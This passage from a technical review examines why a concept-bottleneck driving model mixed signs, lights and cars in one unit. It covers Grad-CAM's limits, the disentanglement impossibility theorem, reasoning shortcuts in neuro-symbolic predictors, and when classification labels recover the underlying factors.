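The mixture is more surprising because the feature extractor had been trained on human labels that separate these objects before the unsupervised learning began. The extractor was Faster R-CNN, a network that draws boxes around objects and names them. Sawada and Nakamura used a version trained on general photographs and then on BDD100K, and kept it frozen while they trained the rest of the model. *BDD100K* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) provides boxes for ten categories of object, including separate categories for traffic signs, traffic lights and cars. *SalienDet* (2023) counts about 176,000 signs, 159,000 lights and 443,000 cars in the training images.

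The concept layer received features from a stage before the detector had named any boxes. The detector uses these features to name objects, so they must contain much of the information that distinguishes a sign from a car. Further layers then condensed them into the 2,048 numbers, and each concept unit took one weighted sum of those. Some of the mixing could have happened during the condensing. But the labelled units for red lights and for cars used weighted sums of the same 2,048 numbers, and their maps differed in sensible ways, so at least a rough separation was probably possible. How clean it could have been is uncertain, because Sawada and Nakamura give no scores for individual concepts.

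Replacing the detector with Inception-v3, a network trained to classify whole photographs, lowered the action score from 0.658 to 0.485 and the concept score from 0.342 to 0.16. The maps for labelled concepts no longer fell on the right objects. Much of the combined model's performance on street scenes therefore depended on an extractor that had learned about road objects from labels.

### How Grad-CAM makes a map

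The evidence for the mixed unit is a *saliency map*, a heat map of the image regions that most affect a chosen unit or output. Sawada and Nakamura made theirs with a method that Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*. The method starts from the maps that a layer's filters produce, called feature maps, and takes four steps:

1. For every position in every feature map, compute how fast the chosen unit's value would rise if the feature were slightly stronger there.
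2. Average these rates over all positions in a feature map, which gives one weight per map.
3. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add the maps together.
4. Set negative values to zero and enlarge the result to the size of the image.

The map has only as many cells as each feature map. In the module that Sawada and Nakamura adapted from Xu and colleagues, the final features form a 7-by-7 grid. If they used that layer, each cell covers about 103 by 183 pixels of the street image, easily large enough to merge a distant signal with the sign next to it.

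The averaging in the second step can cause a more serious error, as Draelos and Carin (2020) pointed out in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. Take an invented filter that responds equally to a sign and to a car, and a concept unit that uses this filter only at the sign's position:

| | At the sign | At the car |
|---|---|---|
| Filter's response | 1 | 1 |
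| Effect on the concept unit | 1 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| HiResCAM | 1 | 0 |

Grad-CAM averages the two effects to 0.5 and highlights both objects, even though the car doesn't affect the unit. HiResCAM, Draelos and Carin's alternative, multiplies response and effect at each position and highlights only the sign. The two methods agree when a network averages each feature map over all positions and then applies a single linear layer, because the effect is the same at every position. The driving model instead flattens its feature maps into a single list and gives each position its own weights, so the methods can disagree.

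In trained networks too, Grad-CAM can highlight parts of an image that do not affect the output. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2024), Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau built an image classifier that could not use the bottom 24% of the picture. They then gave it pictures with one animal in the usable part and another in the unusable part. By their measure, about 22% of the strength of the Grad-CAM maps fell in the unusable part, while HiResCAM put nothing there. Some of the apparent mixing in the driving model could therefore come from Grad-CAM itself. HiResCAM would be a useful check, although its formal guarantee covers networks with one fully connected layer after the feature maps, and the driving model has two.

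Even an accurate map shows where a unit gets its information but not what the information is. The unit might respond when any of the three objects appears, or only when all three do. It might also track a single property of the scene, such as being close to a junction. One image isn't enough to tell which of these is right, and Sawada and Nakamura don't report how the unit's value changes when the sign or the cars are missing.

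### Doubts about saliency maps, and a reply

Sawada and Nakamura warn that methods applied after training can be unreliable, citing *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and checked whether its saliency maps changed. They also compared maps from a network trained on correct labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels. Some popular methods produced nearly the same maps regardless, and these often looked like the output of a simple edge detector.

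Grad-CAM passed both tests, so the study is not evidence against the driving maps in particular. The methods that failed included Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with Grad-CAM to add finer detail. Their failure shows that a map can look convincing without reflecting what the network has learned. But passing the tests is not strong evidence in a map's favour. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the weight test depend on the task, and that one of the failed methods passed when the tasks were redesigned.

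In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues made saliency maps for labelled concepts in models trained on bird images. The map for "wing pattern" highlighted the entire bird, and the map for "leg color" didn't highlight the leg. They concluded that the learned concepts didn't correspond to anything meaningful in the image, though they conceded that existing saliency methods might be poorly suited to the question. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reported similar maps and noted that a model could predict a concept about a part of the bird without using that part of the image.

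Sawada and Nakamura replied that this conclusion is "not necessarily valid", because the maps for their labelled driving concepts highlighted sensible areas. They attributed the difference to the feature extractor, citing the poor maps they got from Inception-v3. That comparison gives their explanation some support, but the Inception version also predicted the concepts badly, and a unit that hasn't learned to recognise cars is unlikely to produce a good map of them.

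Besides the extractor, the two studies differ in their saliency methods and labels. Margeloiu and colleagues used three other saliency methods, not Grad-CAM. Every bird of a species also has the same labels, so a network can infer leg colour from the plumage without using the legs. Driving labels describe the individual image, which rules out that shortcut. The reply therefore shows that labelled concepts can produce sensible maps in some settings. It gives less support to the map of the mixed unit, because there was no label to compare that map with. However, Sawada and Nakamura came to a similar view of the modified SENN as a whole. In their follow-up paper, *C-SENN* (2022), they call its concepts hard to interpret and partly blame the discriminator.

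## Why can the data alone not single out the human concepts?

More street images may not separate the signs, signals and cars that the driving model mixed, because several sets of factors can explain the same images equally well, however many images there are. People may recognise only one of these sets as their own concepts.

### What makes a model identifiable

*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) defines a model as identifiable if two different settings of its parameters never produce the same distribution of observations. It gives the example of a coin that lands heads with probability θ. We can learn θ from enough tosses. Now suppose a computer simulates the coin by drawing a number from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads whenever the number is positive. The probability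 of heads then depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 1 gives 84% heads, and so does a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 2. We can't tell these settings apart from any number of tosses, and a better estimation method wouldn't help, because identifiability is a property of the model.

For learned concepts, the observations are images, and the unknowns are the factors and the *generator*, the function that turns factor values into an image. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) requires only that each recovered factor depends on a single true one, so the factors may be recovered in a different order or on a different scale. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2022) argues that explanations need this guarantee. If a method can't recover the factors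 even when researchers know them, there is little reason to trust the concepts it finds elsewhere.

### Two Gaussian factors

Take two independent factors, an object's redness a and its size b, each with a standard Gaussian distribution (mean zero, variance one). Their joint density is

p(a, b) = (1/2π) exp(−(a² + b²)/2)

It depends only on a² + b², the squared distance from the origin. A plot of many objects would therefore be a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. Now mix the factors as in the rotated code described earlier:

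u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2.

When we square u and v and add the results, the cross terms cancel, which leaves u² + v² = a² + b². A rotation also doesn't stretch or compress the cloud, so the density of u and v has the same formula as that of a and b, and u and v are independent standard Gaussians too.

Suppose the true generator G produces each image as G(a, b). We can build a second generator that takes u and v, undoes the rotation and then applies G. If we feed it independent standard Gaussians, it produces every image exactly as often as the true generator does. Somebody who has only the images can't tell whether the underlying factors are redness and size or the two mixtures. Other rotation angles also work, so there are infinitely many such generators.

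Statisticians met this problem decades ago in factor analysis, where they call it factor rotation. Hyvärinen and colleagues also explain it by counting. Variances and covariances completely determine a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. Two observed variables have two variances and one covariance, which are too few to determine the four unknown weights in a linear mixture of two factors.

### Any independent continuous factors

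Rotation alone works only because Gaussian clouds are round. Two independent factors spread evenly between 0 and 1 fill a square, and a rotation by 45 degrees turns the square into a diamond. At the diamond's left or right corner, the vertical coordinate has to be in the middle, so the rotated factors are no longer independent. (For linear mixtures this is enough to recover independent factors, provided that at most one is Gaussian.) But image generators aren't linear, and a nonlinear rival can turn the square into a round cloud before rotating it:

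1. Replace each factor's value with its cumulative probability, the share of cases with a lower or equal value. The results are spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each cumulative probability with the standard Gaussian value that has the same cumulative probability. For example, 0.9 becomes 1.28.
3. Rotate the two Gaussian values.
4. Convert each rotated value back to a cumulative probability, and then to the value with that cumulative probability in the original factor's distribution.

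The first, second and fourth steps treat each factor separately, so they can't make independent factors dependent. The rotation can't either, because by then the factors are Gaussian. The new factors therefore have the same joint distribution as the old ones. Here are three examples with factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, for which the first step and the last conversion change nothing:

| Old factors a, b | As Gaussians | After rotation | New factors |
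|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5 | 1.28, 0 | 0.91, 0.91 | 0.82, 0.82 |
| 0.6, 0.5 | 0.25, 0 | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.57, 0.57 |
| 0.9, 0.9 | 1.28, 1.28 | 1.81, 0 | 0.97, 0.50 |

Only *a* changes between the first and second rows, and both new factors fall. Only *b* changes between the first and third rows, and one new factor rises while the other falls.

Requiring independence excludes some codes, but not enough to single one out. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) describes a ball that is equally likely to be anywhere on a field. Its coordinates along the two sides are independent, while its distance and direction from a fixed point generally aren't, so requiring independence favours the coordinates. But the four steps turn those coordinates into infinitely many other independent pairs, which meet the requirement equally well.

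### The theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, used this construction to prove a general theorem. It assumes that there are at least two factors, z₁ to z_d, and that they are independent and have a probability density, which makes them continuous. It concludes that there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f, from the set of possible factor values onto itself, with two properties:

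- f(z) has the same distribution as z.
- ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ is non-zero for every i and j, at almost every point.

The second property means that a small change in any old factor changes every new one. Locatello and colleagues call such factors completely entangled.

With more than two factors, the proof needs a matrix that preserves distances, as a rotation does, and has no zero entries. They build one from a vector w of length 1. Its first entry is √α, for any α between 0 and 0.5, and its other entries are all √((1 − α)/(d − 1)). The matrix is

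A = I − 2wwᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. A is a reflection, so it preserves distances. Its diagonal entries are 1 − 2wᵢ² and the others are −2wᵢwⱼ, and none of these is zero. (The published proof omits the 2 in the second expression, which doesn't affect the argument.) Each α gives a different matrix, hence the infinite family. With two factors and α ≈ 0.146, the matrix produces (a − b)/√2 and −(a + b)/√2, the pair from the Gaussian example up to order and sign.

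The other steps act on one factor at a time, so by the chain rule ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ is the matrix entry Aᵢⱼ multiplied by slopes that are non-zero almost everywhere, which completes the proof.

Suppose a method finds a code that is perfectly disentangled with respect to z. There is another generator that produces the same distribution of images from f(z), and the code is entangled with respect to those factors. Because the method receives only images, it would learn the same code whichever generator was the real one, so it must be wrong in at least one case. Locatello and colleagues conclude that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without *inductive biases*, which are built-in preferences for some solutions over others.

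Dropping the assumption that the factors are independent doesn't solve the problem. Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result for dependent factors, and Gresele and colleagues point out that when the images are separate random draws, no assumption about the factors' distribution is enough by itself to single out the factors.

The theorem assumes continuous concepts, but many driving concepts are simply present or absent. Mixing can still go undetected for these. If two concepts are independent and each is present in half the images, replacing the second with "both present or both absent" gives a pair with exactly the same distribution. This particular replacement changes the distribution if the second concept is present in only 10% of images, because the new variable then depends on the first concept. The theorem therefore doesn't carry over automatically to yes-or-no concepts.

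### The older result

Locatello and colleagues acknowledged that their theorem would not surprise specialists in *independent component analysis*, the field that tries to recover independent factors from their mixtures. Twenty years earlier, Hyvärinen and Pajunen had shown in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (1999) that the problem always has infinitely many solutions if nothing restricts the function that mixes the factors. Their proof extends a construction that Georges Darmois published in 1952.

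Darmois's construction works like a growth chart. Given people's heights and weights, it replaces each person's weight with their percentile among people of the same height. At every height, the percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so height and percentile are independent, whatever biological factors produced the measurements. Starting from weight instead would give a different independent pair.

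The brightness of a single pixel could count as one of an image's independent factors, which *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018) calls "absurd". Any mixture of the observed variables could count as one too. *Separation methods for nonlinear mixtures* (Jutten, Karhunen and colleagues, 2003) therefore distinguishes between finding some independent components and finding the original ones. The first is always possible, but the components found may have little to do with the original factors.

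Hyvärinen and colleagues describe the later theorem as a slight variation on Darmois's construction. Locatello and colleagues say it added an explicit way to build two sets of factors that are completely entangled with each other. This made the old result relevant to researchers who were then trying to disentangle factors by making units independent.

### β-VAE and its variants

Most of those researchers used a *variational autoencoder*, or VAE. Instead of a single value, a VAE's encoder gives each unit a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the decoder receives a random draw from that Gaussian. Besides the reconstruction error, each unit adds a penalty for differing from a standard Gaussian:

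½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

The penalty is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, which makes the unit pure noise. When μ = 1 and σ = 0.1, the unit gives the decoder fairly precise information and the penalty is 2.31. Training therefore balances how much the information helps rebuild the image against the penalty for including it.

A *β-VAE* multiplies this penalty by a number β greater than 1, which makes information more expensive. Other methods change the penalty or add another:

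| Method | Change to the VAE's loss |
|---|---|
| AnnealedVAE | Lets the code carry more information as training proceeds |
| FactorVAE and β-TCVAE | Penalise statistical dependence among the units, which they estimate in different ways |
| DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II | Penalise correlations between units and variances other than 1, in the means (I) or mainly in the random draws (II) |

All of these methods are designed to make the units independent across the dataset. The theorem shows that independence is not enough, because the units of a completely entangled code can be just as independent as those of a code that separates the concepts.

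### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues then tested the six methods in practice. They trained each method on seven datasets at six penalty strengths, using 50 random seeds for each combination. A seed determines a network's starting weights and other random choices in training. This produced 12,600 models, all with the same architecture and ten code units. The images were simple, such as white shapes on a black background, rendered cars and photographs of toys. In three of the datasets, the shapes had random colours, noisy backgrounds or patches of Munch's *The Scream* behind them. Because the true factors were known, the researchers could calculate six disentanglement scores, including the DCI score.

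The methods' scores overlapped heavily, and no method was consistently best. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. Locatello and colleagues concluded that seeds and settings seem to matter more than the method. Seeds and settings do matter more when combined, but the method's 37% is not negligible. The researchers also chose the six penalty strengths in advance, so some methods might have done better with other values.

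Stronger penalties generally made the random draws less correlated with one another, as intended. But the means, which researchers normally use as the code, generally became more correlated. The main exception was DIP-VAE-I, which penalises correlations between the means directly.

With scores varying this much, a user needs some way to pick out a good model. Locatello and colleagues looked for one that didn't require the true factors:

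- No fixed rule for choosing the penalty strength worked across methods and datasets.
- Quantities that anyone can calculate without labels, such as the reconstruction error, had no clear relationship with the disentanglement scores.
- Settings that worked well on one dataset were only slightly better than random on another. They matched or beat a randomly chosen model in 59.3% of trials when the score stayed the same, and in 54.9% when the score changed too.

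The figure rose to 80.7% when only the seed changed and the dataset and score stayed the same. But choosing settings this way requires knowing that dataset's true factors. Even with good settings, a user without labels would have to guess which of the 50 runs had turned out well.

The experiment also tested a common argument for disentanglement, that it lets a classifier learn from fewer examples. Locatello and colleagues divided classifiers' accuracy after 100 examples by their accuracy after 10,000, and higher disentanglement scores didn't reliably improve this ratio. They advised caution about this result, because none of their methods had reliably produced disentangled codes.

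*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), a longer version of the study, included more than 14,000 models and an eighth dataset. It reached the same main conclusions and also found that the scores did not always agree on which codes were disentangled.

### What the theorem does not show

The theorem rules out a method that works for all generators, but not one that works for the kind of generator behind street scenes. Locatello and colleagues say that such a method needs a suitable bias and data that match it. For example, a preference for codes in which each unit affects a small region of the picture would help with separate objects but not with the weather.

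The theorem shows that the images alone can't rule out mixtures, but it doesn't predict that networks will learn them, because a network's architecture, loss and training procedure also influence which code it learns. If none of these favoured any particular rotation, it would take considerable luck for a network to learn the clean one. The large effect of the random seed is consistent with this, although seeds can also affect scores in other ways, such as by making some training runs fail.

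Under the theorem, redness and size are also mathematically no more natural than their mixtures. The preference for redness and size comes from people, who have words for them and can often change one without the other.

The theorem does not cover the driving model, which was trained on labels as well as images, so it does not directly imply the model's mixed unit. The closest equivalent of the theorem for a SENN is the earlier calculation in which only the sparsity term could differ between clean concepts and a linear mixture of them.

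Finally, the theorem assumes that the images are the only data. In his list of publications, Hyvärinen summarises the 1999 result as applying to data with no temporal structure. Video has temporal structure, but the driving experiment used single frames.

### Why variational autoencoders often did better

Despite the theorem, VAEs had produced some convincingly separate units. For example, one unit of a β-VAE trained on photographs of celebrities controlled the direction a face was turned. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, found this surprising because nothing in the design seemed to favour it. They imagined an ideal code for faces, with one unit each for head angle, skin brightness and hair length. After a rotation, the first unit might be

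0.75 × head angle + 0.25 × skin brightness + 0.61 × hair length

and the decoder could rebuild the face just as well. Rolínek and colleagues proved that the idealised VAE loss also stays the same, because its target, the standard Gaussian, is round.

In practice, programmers simplify the loss calculation by giving each unit separate noise, which breaks the symmetry between rotations. Rolínek and colleagues showed that separate noise pushes the network towards units whose small changes affect the picture in orthogonal directions. They called this an accident because they assumed the noise had been made separate for convenience, not for disentangling.

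A preference for particular rotations helps only if it favours the right one. In *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) argued that the standard test datasets happen to suit VAEs, because the true factors line up with the directions the loss favours. To test this, they altered the images slightly while keeping every factor intact. The leading VAE methods then failed to disentangle the factors, while a method that wasn't based on VAEs did as well as before. This is strong evidence that the earlier successes depended on the datasets as well as the methods.

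The preference can lead a network away from the right answer. *Independent Subspace Analysis for Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) describes a small example in which training started from the true model, which had three components. An ordinary VAE loss made the components more orthogonal than they were in the true model. With β = 5, one component disappeared and the other two became fully orthogonal. According to the paper, the result is disentangled but misrepresents the data.

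Simon and colleagues make the preference an explicit assumption. They prove that factors are identifiable if their effects on the picture are orthogonal and some further conditions hold, and they present this as a challenge to the impossibility result. But the two results are compatible, because the impossibility result allows any generator, while Simon and colleagues exclude those whose factors have non-orthogonal effects. They justify the exclusion by arguing that orthogonal effects are part of what makes something a concept.

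## Does predicting the right action require separate concepts?

The driving model learned from action labels as well as images, and the labels could in principle separate concepts that the images alone cannot. A network would have to distinguish a red light from a car if the right action depended on the difference. But different situations often call for the same action, and a network can then predict that action without distinguishing them.

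### One unit instead of three

Suppose a car must stop if there is a red light, a stop sign or another car ahead, and may go otherwise. A network can predict the action perfectly with one unit for each of the three, or with a single unit that is on whenever any of them is present.

To count the possibilities, sort scenes into 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 types according to which of the three are present. The network describes each type with three units that are either on (1) or off (0), and a fixed rule outputs "stop" if at least one unit is on. Here are three codes that always give the right action:

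| Scene | Separate | Merged | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 000 | 000 | 000 |
| Red light | 100 | 100 | 110 |
| Stop sign | 010 | 100 | 010 |
| Car | 001 | 100 | 001 |
| Red light, stop sign | 110 | 100 | 100 |
| Red light, car | 101 | 100 | 111 |
| Stop sign, car | 011 | 100 | 011 |
| All three | 111 | 100 | 101 |

In the scrambled code, the second unit is on when either the red light or the stop sign is present, but not both. A person would hardly call that a concept, but no information is missing, because every scene type has its own code.

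How many such codes are there? The empty scene must get 000, the only code that leads to "go". Each of the other seven types can get any of the seven remaining codes, and the choices are independent, so there are 7⁷ = 823,543 possibilities. Only six of these are mere relabellings of the separate code, because there are 3 × 2 × 1 ways to assign three concepts to three units. (A unit can't be on when its concept is absent, since the empty scene would no longer be 000.)

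If no two scene types can share a code, the code preserves all the information. There are then seven possible codes for the first stop scene, six for the next, and so on, which gives 7! = 5,040 possible assignments. That is far fewer, but 5,034 of them still aren't relabellings. The reconstruction term in a SENN encourages distinct codes, as does the discriminator in the driving model, though more weakly.

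The driving model also learns how to get from concepts to actions, so more ways of assigning codes to scenes fit the action labels. If the final layer could learn any rule, the empty scene could have any of the eight codes and each of the other seven scenes could have any of the remaining seven, for a total of 8 × 7⁷ = 6,588,344 assignments. These counts aren't probabilities, because training doesn't pick an assignment at random.

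### The general result

In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) proved a general version of this count. They studied *neuro-symbolic predictors*, in which a network turns an image into concepts, and human-written rules turn those concepts into an answer. Developers usually train these predictors on the answers alone. A *reasoning shortcut* is a set of learned concepts that fits the training answers as well as possible but doesn't match the true concepts.

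Let α be a map from true concepts g to learned ones, and let β be the rule that turns concepts into an answer. The map fits the training data if

β(α(g)) = β(g)

for every combination g that occurs in the data. The true concepts always fit, and every other map that fits is a shortcut. If every combination occurs and n of them lead to a given answer, there are nⁿ ways to map those n combinations, and the total is the product over all answers. For the stop example this is 1¹ × 7⁷. The result assumes that the image determines the concepts, that the concepts determine the answer, and that the network is flexible enough to learn any map.

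By this definition, swapping red lights and stop signs is also a shortcut, because the rules refer to the concepts by name. Swapping concepts learned without labels is harmless because nobody has named them yet, and only mixing them is a problem.

Collecting more images of the same kinds doesn't remove shortcuts, because the count already assumes that every combination occurs. Marconato and colleagues analyse several other remedies, and their formulas give these numbers for the stop example:

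| Added requirement | Maps that fit |
|---|---|
| None | 7⁷ = 823,543 |
| A second task in which red lights don't matter | 6⁶ = 46,656 |
| A different code for every scene type | 7! = 5,040 |
| Concept labels for four of the seven stop scenes | 7³ = 343 |
| Each unit depends only on its own concept | 1 |

The second task could be driving an ambulance that may pass red lights. Only in the scene with just a red light must a car stop when an ambulance need not, so that scene's code is fixed. The other six stop scenes remain interchangeable. Concept labels fix the code of each scene type they cover, and each one covered divides the count by seven. Only one map meets the last requirement, because the empty scene forces each unit to be off when its concept is absent, and the scenes with one concept force each unit to be on when its concept is present.

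### How often shortcuts occur

Marconato and colleagues tested whether networks learn shortcuts by training three types of predictor on two tasks, using every combination of concepts. One task was to decide whether the number of ones among three bits is odd, and the other was to add two handwritten digits. For each predictor and task, they collected 30 models that answered almost perfectly. All of the models for the bits had learned a shortcut, as had between 83% and 100% of the models for the digits. No models learned a shortcut when the network had to process each bit or digit separately.

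That remedy works well for digits because they are separate images. In a street scene, someone would first have to find the part of the picture that contains each concept, which is much of what the network is supposed to learn. Separate processing also failed when the training data included only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs. The predictors' F1 scores were between 0.85 and 0.99 for the sums but below 0.01 for the digits.

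In one experiment, adding a second task was very effective at getting networks to read digits correctly. The training examples were 0 + 1 = 1, 0 + 2 = 2 and 1 + 3 = 4, and a network can get all three sums right by reading 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4. If it must also predict the products, this misreading fails, because it would compute 0 × 2 as 1 × 1 and get 1 instead of 0. Networks trained on sums alone scored about zero on the digits, while networks trained on both tasks scored at least 0.98.

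### Shortcuts in the driving data

Marconato and colleagues also trained a predictor on BDD-OIA, the driving dataset that Sawada and Nakamura used. They wrote rules connecting the 21 concepts to the four actions, for example that a car can't both stop and move forward. By their formula, about 10⁹⁰³ maps fit these rules. That number includes the 7⁷ from the stop example, because any one of three concepts (a green light, a clear road or traffic to follow) is a reason to move forward.

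| Training | Action F1 | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Action labels | 0.714 | 0.394 |
| Action labels and entropy penalty | 0.721 | 0.481 |
| Action and concept labels | 0.682 | 0.605 |
| Action and concept labels, and entropy penalty | 0.683 | 0.617 |
| Sawada and Nakamura's combined model | 0.708 | 0.621 |

The entropy penalty encourages the network to use all the values of a concept about equally often. It helped somewhat, but concept labels helped much more, at the cost of about three points on the actions. (The last row is much higher than the 0.658 and 0.342 that Sawada and Nakamura reported for their model, perhaps because the two papers average F1 differently.)

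Marconato and colleagues also compared true and predicted combinations of concepts. For some actions, the predictor trained only on action labels gave the same combination for every scene, which is the merged code from the stop example. Swapped concepts could also cause a low concept score, and would be harmless for unsupervised concepts, but they can't explain this result because swapping would keep different scenes distinct. Concept labels mostly prevented the collapse, but failed for left turns, where many of the labels were wrong.

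The predictor received 2,048 features per image from Sawada and Nakamura's pretrained layers. Since concept labels raised the concept score so much with the same features, the features must have contained concept information that the network had no need to use when trained on action labels. This fits the driving model's mixed unit well, but it doesn't prove that action labels caused the mixing there, because that model also had concept labels for its other units and learned its own rule.

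The best-known example of a shortcut in driving is a predictor that confuses pedestrians with red lights. Both require the car to stop, so the car still acts correctly. But if somebody reuses the concepts in an ambulance that may pass red lights, the ambulance could drive at pedestrians. The 2023 paper presents this as an illustration of what the rules allow and doesn't report measuring it. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a case closer to the mixed unit, in which the "red light" concept is on for either pedestrians or red lights. It also warns that if developers later add a rule about stop signs, the network may treat stop signs as red lights.

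### Later work on finding and reducing shortcuts

Developers can check for shortcuts before training, because the number of shortcuts depends on the rules and on which combinations of concepts occur. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) provide formal procedures for this check and a set of test tasks. They call learning high-quality concepts "a far-from-solved problem". *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. The stop rule has an obvious symmetry, since it stays the same if we exchange red lights and stop signs.

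Another approach is to flag shortcuts rather than prevent them. In *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) train several networks that all predict the answers well but disagree about the concepts as much as possible, and then average their predictions. Suppose one network classifies both pedestrians and red lights as red lights, and another classifies both as pedestrians. The average gives each concept a probability of 50%, so the user can see that neither is reliable. Green lights keep a high probability because the networks agree about them. On four datasets, including a driving task, the method made three types of predictor less confident in concepts affected by shortcuts. It also helped choose which images people should label. However, it doesn't separate the concepts by itself, and it can only flag a mixture if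 some of the networks avoid it.

A single network that predicts each concept independently can't express this kind of doubt properly. If it gives "pedestrian" and "red light" a probability of 50% each, it also implies a 25% chance that neither is present, in which case the car could go. *Moose* (2026) recounts a proof of the general point and lists two remedies. One is to average several networks. The other is to replace the independent predictions with a diffusion model, which can represent the concepts jointly.

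Most of this research assumes that people supply the rules. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to models that also learn the rule, in their final layer, which brings it closer to the driving model. The paper gives conditions under which such a model recovers both the concepts and the rule. In the experiments, existing methods often failed to meet these conditions, even with several remedies combined.

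A few labels may be enough in simple cases. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses one labelled image per digit to show the network what each concept looks like, which rules out assignments that don't match the examples. A street image would be a less precise example of a red light, because it usually shows many other things. In a 2025 overview, Marconato and colleagues call it an open problem to reduce shortcuts without a significant labelling cost.

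### When classification recovers the factors

There is also theoretical evidence that labels for a task can be enough. In *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) proved that, under certain conditions, the second-to-last layer of an ordinary classifier trained with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, recovers the underlying factors up to a linear map.

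They describe each image by a list of d continuous factors, z, scaled to have length 1, so that z is a point on a sphere. Each class c has a typical point v_c, and its images cluster around that point with density proportional to exp(κ v_c·z), where a larger κ means a tighter cluster. If all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the log of the odds between class c and a reference class a:

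ln [p(c | z) / p(a | z)] = κ(v_c − v_a)·z

A standard classifier computes its own log odds as β(w_c − w_a)·f(x), where f(x) is the layer's output, β is a scale and the w's are the final layer's weights. When the loss is as low as possible, the classifier's odds equal the true ones:

β(w_c − w_a)·f(x) = κ(v_c − v_a)·z

Every class other than a gives one such equation. If the differences v_c − v_a span the factor space, the equations relate f(x) to z by a linear map. With d factors, spanning the space requires at least d + 1 classes.

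Even when the theorem applies, the units can be mixtures of factors, because the rotated code for redness and size is also a linear map of the factors. The theorem therefore guarantees that a concept vector exists for each factor, but finding those vectors is a separate problem.

In simulations that matched the assumptions, with five factors and 100 classes, a linear map from the learned layer explained 99.8% of the variation in the true factors. It explained 97.5% with ten classes, the smallest number tested. It explained only 82.1% with 20 factors and 100 classes, and 65.5% with five factors in very tight clusters. None of the simulations had fewer classes than factors.

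Results on standard test images suggest that networks can recover more than the theorem guarantees. Shapes 3D, a set of images of simple objects in a room, has only four object shapes, the same as the number of driving actions. Reizinger and colleagues trained a network to recognise the shape. A linear decoder could then predict the object's size and orientation from the network's features, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.93, compared with 0.21 and 0.04 from the raw pixels. This is good evidence that a network trained on a few classes can keep information about other factors. But the features came from a layer with 512 units, and this test didn't include an untrained network for comparison, so it isn't clear how much of the effect came from the shape labels.

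They also tried to decode 17 human-annotated properties from networks trained on ImageNet, and did better than chance on most of them. They could decode some properties, such as whether an image was unusually dark or bright, even from untrained networks or raw pixels.

### Four actions and the theorem's premises

The driving task differs from the theorem's setting in several ways:

| Theorem | Driving model |
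|---|---|
| Each image has one class | An image can have several actions |
| More classes than factors | Four actions and at least 21 concepts |
| Continuous factors | Concepts that are mostly present or absent |
| Final layer with the same weights for every image | Weights that change with the image |
| Encoder free to learn any continuous function | Concept units built on a frozen feature extractor |

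The task has too few classes for this argument. Sawada and Nakamura trained the model with a separate yes-or-no loss for each of the four actions, which would give at most four equations even if the rest of the argument carried over. Treating every combination of actions as its own class would give 2⁴ = 16 classes and at most 15 equations. That is still too few for the 21 labelled concepts, and street scenes vary in other ways too.

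The changing weights matter just as much. In the theorem, the same weights apply to every image, so differences in the odds must come from differences in f(x). In the driving model, the weights θ can change from image to image, so the odds can differ even when the concepts are the same. The stability term discourages this only near the training images.

The theorem also needs classes that overlap, so that factors influence how likely each class is. Those gradual changes in probability reveal the factors. In the stop example, a red light and a stop sign both make stopping certain, so the probabilities don't distinguish them, which is why the theorem doesn't contradict the results on reasoning shortcuts. Real driving labels lie in between, because annotators disagree about some scenes, and a distant red light may make "stop" less likely than a near one. Such differences probably aren't regular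 enough to separate 21 concepts.

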